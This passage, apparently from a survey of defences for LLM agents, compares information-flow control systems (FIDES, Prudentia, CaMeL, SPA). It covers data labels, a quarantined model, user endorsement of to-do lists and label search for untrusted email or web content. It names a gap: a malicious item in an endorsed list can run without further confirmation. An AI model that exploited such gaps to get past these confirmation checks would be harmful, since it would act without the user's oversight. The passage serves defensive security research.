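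Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES. It describes the labels and policies to the planner's model and requires the model to justify revealing a hidden variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call, so a to-do list with ten consequential tasks needs one request instead of ten. But if the user overlooks a malicious item in the list, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

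The measurements assume that users approve every legitimate call and stop every attack, so they don't test the effect of confirmation fatigue.

### Where an influence estimate could still help

Costa and colleagues' framework allows label search, which would be most useful after the planner has revealed a hidden variable. Suppose the user asks what the furniture email says, the agent reads it, and the user then asks the agent to pay the rent. The context is now untrusted, so FIDES would block the payment even though the email is unrelated to it. The program could remove the email and everything the agent wrote after reading it, keep the user's requests, and run the model again.

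The agent doesn't strictly need an estimate here, because the payment tool's policy already states which labels it accepts. The program could remove all text the policy rules out and use the call the agent then makes. An estimate would help predict whether the agent could still complete the task without that text. It would also help if the agent were saving an answer for later and no tool had yet set a limit on the label.

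An agent could also estimate influence on the quarantined model's answer. If this model reads a public web page and a private note, FIDES labels its answer private. Label search could check whether the page alone was enough and, if so, have the model write a new answer from the page. CaMeL could do the same, since it also tracks restrictions while the program runs. SPA would need a second check at run time, because it approves or rejects the whole plan before there is any output to examine.
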